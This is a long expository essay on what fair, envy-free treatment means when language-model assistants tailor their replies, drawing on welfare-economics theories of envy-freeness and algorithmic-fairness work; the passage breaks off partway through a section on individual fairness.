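# What counts as the same treatment when a language-model assistant tailors every response

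## How an assistant comes to answer two people differently, and what the envy test asks

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use a trained statistical model to generate text in answer to typed requests. The companies behind them now tailor that text to the person who asks. Envy-freeness is a fairness test from economics. An arrangement passes if no one, judging by their own preferences, would rather have what another person received. To apply the test to a tailored assistant, we first have to decide what each person received, and that question has several plausible answers.

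Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, both ask ChatGPT whether ants farm fungi. Ruth has set its personality, a menu option for style and tone, to Efficient. Omar has chosen Cynical. OpenAI publishes sample replies to this question. The Efficient reply is a yes and three dry sentences, one of which names the ant tribe Attini. The Cynical reply adds that the ants protect their crop with bacteria grown on their bodies, and it ends with a joke about people who cannot keep a houseplant alive. OpenAI says that a personality changes ChatGPT's style but not its abilities or safety rules. That is mostly true of these samples, though Ruth isn't told about the bacteria and Omar doesn't get the tribe's name.

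Whether OpenAI treated the two users the same depends on what one compares. They read different words, but they had the same style menu, and if each had picked the other's option, the replies would presumably have switched too. A current assistant offers many more points of comparison than a style menu.

### One request, layer by layer

The two accounts may reach different models, meaning different sets of trained weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in late November 2026 people on the Free and Go plans got GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users could select GPT-6 Sol and those on the more expensive plans could select GPT-6 Pro. In October, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) had announced a wider rollout. The gap can grow with each release. Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reported that when OpenAI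 began moving paid chats to GPT-6.2 Sol in November, its announcement did not mention Free and Go. In OpenAI's own tests, the new model followed instructions in 78.1% of especially difficult requests, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6.

The model can also change within one account. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up her weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drops to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level. An employer's administrator can also restrict which models the staff use.

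A provider could go further and train weights for each user. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) pictured personalized assistants as branches of a single model, each depending on a user embedding, a list of numbers that represents one person. Current consumer products seem to work differently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on memory describe stored information and instructions but mention no weights trained for one person. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) likewise place personalization at inference, when a model that never saw the user's data in training produces a reply. But they also cite an experiment in which people preferred models fine-tuned on user preference data to models that only had user information in the prompt, so per-user training remains a plausible option.

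The same model weights can produce different answers for two people because the model computes its reply from its entire input, and the question is only part of that. The input begins with the system prompt, standing text in which the provider, or a business that deploys the assistant, tells the model how to behave. Akbulut and colleagues used the system prompt to build three versions of a chatbot, from which 992 participants sought relationship advice over five days. The control version kept nothing between sessions. In the memory version, the system prompt included a running summary of the participant's earlier conversations. In the survey version, it included a persona that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from an intake questionnaire, where a score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". Participants with a personalized version differed from the control group in how they sought advice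 and shared information, but sustained exposure had more effect than personalization on how close, useful and competent the chatbot seemed to them.

Commercial assistants fill the same space from more sources. Custom instructions are text that the user writes. Memory is material that the software collects and looks up. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT retrieves what appears relevant rather than searching all of this for every reply, so a dietary preference from an old chat may shape a search for restaurants but not the answer to a question about ants.

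Some of the information an assistant uses to tailor its replies is inferred, not typed by the user. Google's Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to a person's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube data and personalizes replies with insights about her and her relationships. To include Photos, she has to let Google group pictures by face and estimate missing locations.

The last reason two people may get different answers is chance. A language model builds its reply piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random according to probabilities it assigns to the options. Ruth could ask about the ants twice, with nothing changed in her account, and get two different replies. A single pair of different answers is therefore weak evidence that an assistant treats two people differently.

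### What users can see and change

Of the three companies, Anthropic shows users this material most clearly. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a list of topics that the user can read, edit or delete one by one. Claude leaves health, race, religion, politics and similar matters out of memory unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables it. Only paying users can have Claude search their past chats.

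ChatGPT users can correct and delete memories too, and a list of sources may appear under a personalized reply. But OpenAI cautions that the memory summary leaves things out and that the sources may not show every factor behind a response. Even with memory off, ChatGPT still makes some limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. So Ruth cannot list everything that shapes the replies she gets, let alone the ones Omar gets.

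A Gemini user can regenerate a personalized reply by selecting "Try without personalization". Comparing the two replies shows her roughly how her stored information changed the answer, though some of the difference may be due to chance. She cannot see how Omar's information would have changed it. Access to personalization has also depended on where users live and whether they pay. In early 2026 Google limited Personal Intelligence to adult subscribers in the United States. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google opened the use of past chats to free accounts that February, it left out Europe for the time being.

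### Notation

A few symbols keep these layers apart.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | two users |
| x | a request, what the user asks in a given conversation |
| q_i | user i's typical mix of requests, as a probability distribution over x |
| s_i | user i's state: everything the assistant holds about her besides the request, including memory, custom instructions, system prompt and inferred profile |
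| θ_i | the underlying model that serves user i, with any weights specific to her |
| y | a response |
| π_i | user i's response policy, the rule that turns any request from her into a response |
| u_i(x, y) | the value user i places on getting response y to request x |

The policy π_i(y | x) = p(y | x, s_i, θ_i) combines the model and the state. It gives the probability that the assistant produces y when user i asks x. In the ant example, x is the same for both users. If Ruth and Omar are on the same plan and use the same thinking settings, θ is the same too, but s differs because of the personalities. Their requests would also differ over a month. Omar may ask mostly about tax and Ruth about chemistry, in which case q_Ruth and q_Omar have little in common even if the assistant applies the same policy to both.

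### Stored facts and handling instructions

The user state holds two kinds of content that matter differently for fairness. Stored facts describe the person, such as her job or her diagnosis. Handling instructions specify how to treat her: how long and how candid the answers should be, what tone to use, and what to refuse. The user state is then s_i = (f_i, h_i), where f_i is the facts and h_i is the instructions.

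People already make this distinction when they describe these systems. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) explains that custom instructions cover what ChatGPT should know about the user and how she prefers it to respond. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of personalization. In knowledge personalization, the model retains and uses information about a person; in preference personalization, it adapts length, formality or technicality; and in value personalization, it adapts to her ideology or values. Knowledge falls under stored facts. Preferences and values mostly enter as handling instructions, though a value can also be stored as a fact, as when the assistant records "she is a socialist" about Ruth rather than "argue from socialist premises".

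The products' menus do not separate facts about a user from preferences about how the assistant should answer. Claude's memory keeps a user's role and projects together with her communication preferences. In ChatGPT, a saved memory may contain a preference for serious, professional answers, and OpenAI notes that such an entry can override the personality she picked. We therefore have to sort entries by content, and some are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of a sensitive topic worth saving. The allergy is a fact, but in a conversation about recipes it works just like an instruction to leave out wheat.

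The line between handling instructions and stored facts still matters because people want different things from the two. Ruth might well prefer Omar's handling instructions if they get him franker criticism of his drafts. But she wouldn't want his stored facts, because an assistant that believed she had his job and his allergies would serve her worse. Her not wanting them doesn't show whether the company has treated her fairly.

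### The envy test

The test comes from the theory of dividing goods. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, trace it to work that the economist Duncan Foley published in 1967, and they carry it over to services that pick songs, news or job ads for each user. Let b_i be user i's bundle, whatever counts as having gone to her, and let U_i(b) be the value she places on a bundle b. The arrangement is envy-free if, for every pair of users i and j,

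U_i(b_i) ≥ U_i(b_j).

Envy here is a technical term meaning only that Ruth would rather have Omar's bundle than her own. She need not resent him or know that he exists.

The same U_i appears on both sides of the inequality, so the test doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. If Ruth values her own bundle at 8 and Omar's at 5, while Omar, using a different scale, values his own at 0.3 and Ruth's at 0.2, neither envies the other. Multiplying all of Omar's numbers by a hundred doesn't change this, because his 30 is compared only with his 20. Nobody has to decide whether Ruth's 8 is more contentment than Omar's 0.3, which there is no agreed way to do.

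Parity instead requires that people or groups receive the same outputs or the same benefit, whatever they prefer. Do and colleagues name both versions as the usual standards in audits of recommender systems, and they find a fault in each. Requiring equal outputs rules out differences that users want. If Ruth likes short answers and Omar likes long ones, an assistant that gives each the length they like fails a parity check on length, but it passes the envy test so long as each likes the rest of what they get. If the best available answer is worth 8 to one user and 5 to another, requiring equal benefit makes the first user worse off without helping anyone. It also requires comparing how much different people benefit, which the envy test avoids.

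If everyone has an identical bundle, no one can prefer another's, so equal bundles guarantee envy-freeness. Equal benefit does not guarantee it. Ruth and Omar may both score 6 on a common scale of benefit while Ruth would score 9 with Omar's bundle, so she envies him. An envy-free arrangement can also leave one person far more satisfied than another.

An assistant can usually give Ruth the same text it gave Omar without taking anything from him, whereas a larger slice of cake for Omar leaves less for Ruth. Economists call goods that can be shared this way non-rival, and Do and colleagues note the same feature in recommendations, where any number of users can receive one item. This makes envy much easier to eliminate. If the provider gives each user the bundle she likes best among all those it could offer anyone, she has no reason to prefer another user's bundle. In practice the provider does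 not know what each user likes best, and Ruth has normally never seen what Omar got, which is why Do and colleagues propose that auditors sometimes show a user the recommendation that another would have received in the same situation.

The computing power that produces the text is rival, however, so an hour of a large model's time spent on Omar is not available to Ruth. OpenAI said of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, that limits on free use could vary with system conditions, and its paid plans still cap daily or weekly use of the strongest models.

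The definition leaves b_i open. For a tailored assistant there are four candidates:

- Ruth's bundle may be the responses, the actual text that the assistant gave her.
- It may be her response policy, the rule by which the assistant would answer any request she might make.
- A third possibility is the underlying model, the trained weights that serve her, including any adapter or embedding made for her alone.
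- Or it may be her memory and settings, meaning what the assistant holds about her and the controls that she, an employer or the software's own inferences exercise over it.

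## How economists and philosophers decided what belongs in the bundle

Foley's definition also didn't specify what b_i includes. This hardly mattered for a stock of finished goods, such as a crate of fruit, because each person's bundle was obviously her share of the fruit. Under ordinary assumptions about preferences, such a stock can always be divided so that nobody envies anybody and nothing goes to waste. Problems arose when economists applied the test to people who also make the goods they share.

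### Bread and rest

Someone who works has less free time than someone who doesn't, so it seems natural to include leisure in the bundle along with consumption. In 1974 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proved that, with this bundle, there may be no arrangement that both passes the envy test and is efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Thomson (2007) explains in *Fair Allocation Rules* that this conflict can arise even with very simple preferences and technology, as long as people differ in productivity.

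Suppose Ruth and Omar each have ten hours a day for baking or resting. Ruth takes an hour to bake a loaf, and Omar takes four. Ruth would give up 1.25 hours of rest for a loaf, and Omar would give up two.

Efficiency settles who works. An hour of baking costs Ruth an hour of rest and yields a loaf that she values at 1.25 hours, so she should bake all day. Omar's hour yields a quarter of a loaf, which he values at only half an hour, so he should rest. (If he had no bread at all, it could also be efficient for him to bake for Ruth, but then he would certainly envy her.) That leaves ten loaves to split. If Ruth gets r of them, she doesn't envy Omar when

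1.25r ≥ 1.25(10 − r) + 10, that is, when r ≥ 9.

Omar doesn't envy Ruth when

2(10 − r) + 10 ≥ 2r, that is, when r ≤ 7.5.

No value of r satisfies both. The table shows three ways of splitting the bread, with each person's valuations in hours of rest. The last column uses a different bundle, proposed by the economist Hal Varian.

| Loaves (Ruth, Omar) | Ruth: own bundle, Omar's | Omar: own bundle, Ruth's | Who envies, counting bread and rest | Who can complain under Varian's bundle |
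|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 8.75, 13.75 | 16, 14 | Ruth | Ruth |
| 8, 2 | 10, 12.5 | 14, 16 | both | Ruth |
| 10, 0 | 12.5, 10 | 10, 20 | Omar | nobody |

The middle row would be impossible with the crate of fruit. If two people each preferred the other's fruit, swapping would make them both better off, so the division couldn't have been efficient. Ruth and Omar can't swap days, because Omar would bake only two and a half loaves in Ruth's ten hours.

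Ruth and Omar can avoid envy if they accept some waste. If both bake all day and share the 12.5 loaves equally, their bundles are identical. If Omar then stops baking and gives up the 2.5 loaves he was making, the value he places on his day rises from 12.5 to 17.5. Ruth loses nothing, but she still has 6.25 loaves and no rest, and she now envies him.

The conflict between efficiency and envy-freeness depends on leisure being something people can consume. In *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors*, Kranich (2017) proved that, under standard assumptions, efficient, envy-free allocations exist in economies where people can use inputs for production but cannot consume them directly. But he argued that envy-freeness is the wrong idea of fairness for such economies, so he did not think its compatibility with efficiency showed that he had the right bundle.

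### Counting what each person produces

Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, kept consumption in the comparison but replaced the other person's leisure with her output. Omar can complain about Ruth's position only if he would rather have her bread, and work as long as *he* would need to bake everything she bakes, than keep his own position. Ruth bakes ten loaves, which would take him forty hours. He can't do that in a ten-hour day, so he has no complaint however the bread is split. Ruth's complaint doesn't change, because Omar bakes nothing and matching his output would take her no time. Any split that gives her nine loaves or more now passes, including the one in which she keeps all ten.

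Whether this is an improvement depends on why Omar is slow. In *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market* (1987), Biswas considered a similar pair, Robert, an efficient worker, and Mary, a less efficient one. Every free-market outcome in his example passes Varian's test. But suppose Mary would have to work twenty-two hours a day to match Robert's output. Biswas doubted that her refusal to do so could show that she deserves to be poor, and he noted that Varian himself had called the definition conservative. Thomson makes the same objection more generally, that highly productive people keep the benefits of their skill. This may be legitimate if they earned the skill through long training, though then the training ought to be in the bundle too, but it is much harder to defend if they were born with it. Varian's comparison also requires knowing how much of the total output each person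 produced, and in joint work there may be no answer.

The opposite proposal treats everyone's time as part of the common stock and divides its value equally. In the baking example, Ruth's day is worth ten loaves and Omar's two and a half, so each gets a budget of 6.25 loaves. Each can then buy rest at the price of the bread they would otherwise have baked. An hour off costs Ruth a whole loaf, which is more than the hour is worth to her, so she works all day and gets 6.25 loaves. Omar buys ten hours of rest for 2.5 loaves and has 3.75 left to eat. Ruth would much rather have his day than hers. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the general problem the slavery of the talented, because people whose labour is valuable have to pay the most for their own free time.

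Biswas also showed that the result can depend on when the comparison starts. Suppose Robert and Mary started with the same options, and neither envied the other when they chose. Robert now earns more because he studied hard while Mary enjoyed her youth. Biswas argued that if Mary, at forty, envies Robert's salary, her envy is not a good criterion of fairness because it leaves out the years in which he gave up what she enjoyed.

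### Dworkin's whole lives

Dworkin built this point into his account of equality in 1981. *Editors' Note*, by the editors who published Varian's assessment of that account, says that Dworkin relied heavily on the economists' idea of an envy-free allocation. He imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who receive equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything there. The auction runs until nobody wants to repeat it. Nobody should then prefer another's lot, since anyone could have bid for it with the same number of shells. In *Dworkin's auction*, Heath (2004) denies any conceptual connection between the auction and envy-freeness. In any case, the envy test can be used without the auction, as Foley used it.

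After the auction the survivors start to work, and some get richer. Dworkin compared the resources people have over a whole life and counted occupation as part of the bundle, so he did not consider this unfair merely because one survivor would like another's savings. Say Ruth opens a bakery and gets up at four every morning for thirty years, while Omar picks coconuts when he is hungry and reads. If they are equally talented, Omar could have done what Ruth did. He may prefer her bank balance to his and still not want her life. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of Dworkin's later book of that name, puts the case similarly: while talents are equal, the poorer islanders have simply preferred leisure to work, and the original equality survives.

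People have unequal talents, and some are born with disabilities that nothing bought at the auction can remove. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) gives Dworkin's formula that a distribution should be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Ambitions belong to the person, so she bears the consequences of having expensive tastes or preferring rest to income. Handicaps and talents are part of her circumstances, and other people may owe her something if hers are worse.

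The line is hard to draw in practice. People practise what they enjoy, and they come to enjoy what they are good at. If Omar bakes slowly, he may have clumsy hands, he may never have cared to learn, or he may have given up early after noticing his hands were clumsy. Tastes raise the same difficulty. Dworkin allowed that a craving someone wishes she didn't have is more like a handicap than an ambition, but he held people responsible for the tastes they identify with. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) report in *Compensation and responsibility* that the philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen would instead hold people responsible only for genuine choices, which may not include an ambition someone absorbed from her upbringing.

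Dworkin replied with a scheme that avoids sorting each person's income into a part due to talent and a part due to ambition. He asked how much insurance people would buy against a misfortune if they had equal means and did not know whether it would strike them. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that nobody can buy such a policy for a condition present at birth, because no insurer covers a risk that has already come true. The market is therefore imaginary, and the state works out the cover an average person would have chosen, collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to those with the condition. Dworkin proposed similar cover against lacking the skills to earn a given income. Officials then have to estimate what an average buyer would want, which is difficult, but they don't have to decide how much of Omar's slowness is his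 own doing.

It is less clear that the insured society passes Dworkin's test. *Dworkin on equality*, another set of course notes from Pomona College, raises the objection that someone who cannot work may receive a generous payment and still prefer the resources of someone who can. Pomona's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* describes one response, which is to enlarge the bundle again so that it includes the hypothetical insurance decision as well as what the person actually has. On this reading she envies no one, because she supposedly chose lower cover in return for lower premiums. But she never made that choice. The notes ask how a decision nobody took could show that a person wouldn't exchange her bundle for someone else's, and the doubt seems justified. The average buyer may be willing to accept a risk that she, knowing what the condition is like, would have paid a great deal to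 avoid.

### One menu for everyone

The Mary who enjoyed her youth had no complaint at the start because she had the same options as Robert. In 1973 the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm generalized this idea, proposing that people have equal opportunities if each chooses from the same set of options. Thomson states what this implies about envy, and the proof is short.

Let B be a menu of bundles available to everyone, and let b_i be the bundle that person i picks. She picks what she likes best, so U_i(b_i) ≥ U_i(b) for every b in B. Person j chose from the same menu, so b_j is also in B. Replacing b with b_j gives

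U_i(b_i) ≥ U_i(b_j).

This holds for every pair, so nobody envies anybody else's choice.

The proof assumes that people know the options and choose well according to their own preferences. If Ruth takes the first item because the menu is two hundred pages long, she may well prefer what Omar found on page ninety. The menu must also let everyone get what they choose at the same time. If Ruth and Omar are offered any mix of work and bread at a rate of one loaf per hour, both will choose to bake for ten hours and expect twenty loaves in total, but there will be only twelve and a half. Thomson therefore looks for families of menus in which, whatever people's preferences, at least one menu leads to choices that can all be met together. Non-rival goods, such as the text of a reply, mostly avoid this problem.

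A result can be envy-free even when people had unequal menus. Suppose a canteen offers Ruth soup, steak or curry and offers Omar only soup. Ruth picks the steak. Omar prefers soup to steak, so he doesn't envy her lunch, but he likes curry best. Thomson defines a stricter condition, *no envy of opportunities*, under which each person must like their own pick at least as much as anything on anyone's menu. Omar's soup fails this condition because he would rather have had the curry on Ruth's menu.

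People with equal menus may also differ in whether they can use the options. A staircase open to everyone is no use to someone in a wheelchair. In *Equality of opportunity*, Roemer (2002) criticized the early work on equal opportunity sets as too abstract and too far from what people ordinarily mean by equal opportunity. One remedy is to describe the options more carefully, listing "reaching the second floor" instead of the staircase. Another is to include the wheelchair user's mobility in the bundle.

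### Traits in the bundle

Fleurbaey (2008), in *To Envy or To Be Envied?*, works with bundles of this second kind. Each person i has an amount of money from transfers, x_i, which is negative if she pays a tax. She also has circumstances y_i, for which she is not responsible, and characteristics z_i, for which she is. Her well-being is u(x_i, y_i, z_i). An arrangement passes if, for every pair i and j,

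u(x_i, y_i, z_i) ≥ u(x_j, y_j, z_i).

On the right-hand side, i takes over j's money and circumstances but keeps her own z_i. If y is health and z is what a person cares about, Omar asks whether he would prefer Ruth's health and money, given what he cares about now. Nobody can give him Ruth's health, and the government can only move money. Fleurbaey observes that often no transfer is large enough, or that people disagree too much about the value of their traits.

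One of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's examples shows how disagreement about what an advantage is worth can make envy unavoidable. Well-being is u = xz + y, where x is money, so a person with a higher z cares more about money relative to y. Suppose Omar has y = 1 and z = 1, while Ruth has y = 3 and z = 3. Omar thinks Ruth's advantage in y is worth two units of money, so he envies her unless he gets at least two units more than she does. Ruth thinks it is worth only two-thirds of a unit and envies him if he gets more than that much extra, so no transfer can satisfy both.

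If Omar and Ruth swap tastes but keep their circumstances, an envy-free transfer becomes possible. Omar, now with z = 3, needs only two-thirds of a unit to make up for his lower y, and Ruth doesn't envy him until he gets more than two units extra. Disagreement therefore rules out an envy-free transfer only when the person who lacks the trait values it more than the person who has it.

When no envy-free option exists, Fleurbaey prefers to rank arrangements by how much money is needed to remove people's envy, rather than by how many people envy whom. With the original tastes, giving Omar four-thirds of a unit more than Ruth leaves each of them two-thirds of a unit short of the amount that would remove their envy. They still envy each other, but any other gap increases the larger shortfall.

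Moving the line between y and z changes what the test requires. If the bundle contains only money, nobody envies anyone else only when everyone receives the same amount, however ill some of them are. If the bundle contains every personal trait, including tastes, z is empty. Omar and Ruth then evaluate every bundle with the same function, so each must be at least as well off as the other, and the envy test requires equal well-being. Unlike the ordinary envy test, this version needs a common scale of well-being. Fleurbaey and Maniquet credit Kolm with setting out this range of criteria in 1972.

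The same problem arises for a tailored assistant, though usually with less at stake. Suppose Ruth gets better answers than Omar from the same model because she writes precise requests and he writes vague ones. Under Varian's reasoning, Omar has no complaint if he thinks answers like hers aren't worth the extra effort they would take him. Someone who counts skill with words as a circumstance, as Dworkin does talents, would say he may have a complaint. Or suppose the assistant has become guarded with Ruth because it has a record of her diagnosis. The provider is responsible for the guarded manner, though not for her illness. A preference for short answers is clearly hers if she typed it into her settings, but less clearly hers if the software inferred it from three hurried evenings and has applied it ever since. Before we can ask whether Ruth envies Omar, we have to decide which parts of her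 situation are her own, and so stay with her in the comparison, and which parts the assistant or its provider gave her.

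## Comparing the responses themselves

The narrowest candidate for Ruth's bundle is the text the assistant actually gave her. Computer scientists have used a bundle much like this for automated decisions in which each person gets a single outcome, such as an advertisement. Balcan and Noothigattu (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, call a decision rule h envy-free on a group of people if, for every two members x and x′,

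u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)).

Here x is a person, not a request. The rule assigns her h(x), and u is how much she values it, from 0 to 1. If the rule involves chance, h(x) is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, and u is her expected value.

The definition works well when people want different things from the same list. Bob may get a credit card with a higher annual fee than Alice's and still prefer it because its rewards suit him. The definition works badly for a decision to grant or refuse a loan. If everybody wants the loan, the value of an outcome is just the chance of getting it. Each person's chance must then be at least as high as everyone else's, so everyone has the same chance whether or not they can repay. Balcan and Noothigattu themselves reject that result.

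### From a sample to everyone

Nobody can check every pair in a large population, so there is also an approximate version. Pick two people at random. The rule passes if

Pr[u(x, h(x)) < u(x, h(x′)) − β] ≤ α.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, at most one random pair in twenty may show envy larger than a tenth of the scale.

Balcan and Noothigattu mainly ask whether a rule that passes on a sample will also pass for people outside it. In general it won't. They construct a population in which a coin flip decides which of two outcomes each person likes, so knowing half the people's tastes doesn't help predict the rest. With ten features per person, the sample contains 524,288 people out of 1,048,576. However one extends the rule to the other half, in at least 4% of random pairs it will almost certainly give the first person something worthless to her and the second person the first's favourite.

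If the rule is simple, a small sample is enough to ensure that envy in the whole population is only slightly more common and slightly larger than in the sample. The main theorem covers rules that choose at random among m simpler rules from a family with low Natarajan dimension, which is the largest number of people for whom the family can produce every combination of two alternative outcomes each. The number of pairs needed grows almost in proportion to that dimension and roughly with m². Linear scoring rules with few features have a low dimension, but a language model is far more flexible, so the theorem offers little help in training one.

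Checking an assistant that already exists is easier, because the step of the proof that deals with a single fixed rule doesn't depend on complexity. If an auditor draws 600 random pairs, she can be about 95% confident that the rate of envy in the population is at most five percentage points higher than in her sample.

She still has to know how much each person values each reply. Balcan and Noothigattu suggest using the expected click rate for advertisements, but an assistant's replies have no comparable measure, and an outside judge may misjudge their value to the person. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for personalized conversations, held the replies fixed and varied whether the evaluator saw the user's profile. The evaluator preferred the reply written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it was hidden and 54.8% when it was shown. Some replies therefore seem badly tailored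 only because the judge doesn't know the person, whereas the envy test relies on the person's own judgement.

### Someone else's cover letter

Suppose Ruth asks for a cover letter to a bakery and gets one with three clichés and the wrong bakery's name. She values it at 2 out of 10. Omar asks for a letter to an accounting firm and gets an excellent one. His letter is worth 0 to Ruth because she isn't applying for an accounting job, so she doesn't envy him, and she still wouldn't if hers were worth only 1. The assistant can therefore serve her almost arbitrarily badly and still pass the test.

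People can all be badly served without envying each other, even when everyone's outcome comes from the same list. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes three outcomes, of which everyone values only the first. The decision-maker does best by giving the second to half the people and the third to the other half. Nobody envies anyone, because nobody gets anything of value. This example depends on the decision-maker's interests conflicting with everyone else's. With an assistant, the same thing can happen without that conflict, because a reply written for one question rarely answers another.

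If Ruth judges Omar's reply simply as something to read, regardless of what she asked, the test can find envy where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose Ruth asked what time it was in Lisbon and Omar asked why ants farm fungi. She might well prefer his answer, even though the assistant answered both properly and she could have asked about the ants herself.

### Comparing only identical requests

The obvious repair is to compare two users only when they made the same request x, and to require

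u_i(x, y_i) ≥ u_i(x, y_j).

This works for a question like the one about ants, because Ruth can read both replies and say whether she would have preferred the one that mentions bacteria.

It works less well for the replies that depend most on personalization. If Ruth and Omar both type "write me a cover letter" and the assistant fills in the jobs it has stored for each of them, the requests match but his letter is still useless to her. We would have to ask how the assistant would have written her letter if it had treated her as it treats him, which compares policies rather than replies. Many requests also have no match. For example, probably nobody else has asked about the damp clause in Ruth's lease.

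Users who make identical requests can also have different needs. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, point out that users leave out details, which the model fills in from what it knows about people's preferences in general. This can favour the majority. If both users ask for a week of dinners and get the same meat-heavy plan, neither can envy the other, though Omar is delighted and Ruth, who eats no meat, has to start again. Park and colleagues study when an assistant should ask a question before it writes. Since preferences are often correlated, the assistant can learn about several of them from one answer, but each question takes the user some effort. The envy test gives the assistant no reason to ask, because the two plans are identical.

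People also word the same question differently. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) found that language models respond inconsistently to questions with the same meaning when the phrasing or the group of users differs. Some groups got replies that varied more within the group and differed more from the replies other groups got. Comparing only identically worded questions would exclude these cases, which may include the users with the best grounds for complaint. The paper also found that rewriting prompts in neutral language reduced the gaps between groups, as did taking a majority vote over several generated answers.

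Matching is even harder in long conversations, because Ruth's fifth message depends on the first four replies. If an early reply misled her, she may later ask a worse question than Omar does. The comparison would then exclude the pair because their questions differ, even though that difference shows the harm the early reply did.

### Before and after the draw

Even a perfect match leaves the problem of chance. Let Ruth and Omar have identical accounts and identical tastes, and let them send the same request. The assistant's policy produces a reply worth 8 to either of them half the time and a reply worth 4 the other half. Each expects

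½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6,

so neither envies the other beforehand. If the draws are independent, both get the 8 a quarter of the time and both get the 4 a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, one has the 8 and the other envies it.

Economists call these the *ex ante* (before the uncertainty resolves) and *ex post* (after it resolves) versions of the test. Gajdos and Tallon (2002), in *Fairness under Uncertainty*, prove that the *ex post* test is stricter. If Ruth doesn't envy Omar under any result of the draw, she doesn't envy him beforehand either, because the comparison she makes beforehand is an average of the comparisons under each result, weighted by the probabilities she assigns to them. The example with 8 and 4 shows that the reverse doesn't hold.

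Balcan and Noothigattu's definition compares treatment before the random draw, since h(x) is a distribution. If the bundle is the text Ruth actually received, the comparison must come after the draw. Comparing before the draw can save a provider money. In one of their examples, put here in terms of advertising, a website does best by showing Ruth an advertisement she considers worthless. She values a second advertisement at 1 and the one Omar sees at ¼. If the site shows her the worthless one three times in four and the second one otherwise, her expected value is ¼, so she does not envy Omar before the draw. The site then loses a quarter of what it would lose under the best non-random rule that satisfies the definition. But on three visits out of four, Ruth would rather see Omar's advertisement than the one she is shown.

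The case for accepting such lotteries comes largely from the division of scarce goods. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, begins with the thought that a random choice sometimes seems fair when there isn't enough of a good for everyone. If two people want the same indivisible object, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. A coin toss gives them equal chances, though *Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees with Fairer Endings* (2025) calls the final allocation "highly unfair". With several objects, a lottery can do better. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, construct lotteries that are envy-free before the draw and nearly so afterwards, meaning that removing one object from the envied person's bundle would end the envy. They also prove that these two properties can't always be combined with economic efficiency.

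Replies are different because Omar's getting an 8 didn't prevent Ruth from getting one too. The assistant could write two drafts for each user and keep the better one, if it can tell which is better. This would raise the expected value from 6 to 7 and lower the chance that one user envies the other from a half to three-eighths, but it would take more computing. Using the same random numbers for both accounts would take less. Ruth and Omar would then always get the same reply, so neither could envy the other, but they would still get the 4 half the time.

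Gajdos and Tallon argue for judging after the draw when people bear a risk they can't influence. They are less sure when someone's own effort changes the odds. An assistant's user is between these cases, since she can ask for another reply, but only if she realizes the first was poor.

Most people's sense of fairness seems to depend on when they are asked. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) had people divide lottery tickets between two parties. In their illustration, household A already holds ten red tickets, and one of twenty tickets will win. Most people give all ten blue tickets to household B, so that each household has a 50% chance. If they learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to split the blue tickets equally, which gives A a 75% chance overall. In the experiment, the most common pattern was to choose equal chances at each stage. About 40% of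 participants preferred to commit in advance and about 30% preferred to stay free to revise, but Andreoni and colleagues conclude from further tests that the most common attitude was to apply a simple rule of equal treatment afresh each time.

The better moment to compare replies depends on how much is at stake in a single reply. Over a hundred requests like the one above, the gap between Ruth's and Omar's average values would typically be about 0.3 points, so it makes sense to judge everyday use by expected value. But if Ruth asks once whether she can combine two medicines and acts on the answer, that answer matters more to her than her average over a hundred questions. An auditor also needs to know how much replies vary by chance before attributing a difference to the user's identity. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026)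 reported an unfairness rate of 5.41% for one model, compared with 1.33% from inconsistency alone, but for another model the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

So far Ruth's preferences have decided whether a difference matters. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, instead require that people who are similar with respect to a task get similar treatment. This is individual fairness. Let M(i) be the probability distribution over outcomes that a rule gives person i. Let d(i, j) be the distance between two people for the task at hand, from 0 for people who should count as alike to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. The rule must satisfy

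D(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j),

where D measures how far apart the two distributions are. One choice for D is half the sum of the differences in probability, ignoring signs. If Ruth gets a short reply 70% of the time and Omar 50%, and all other replies are long, D is 0.2.

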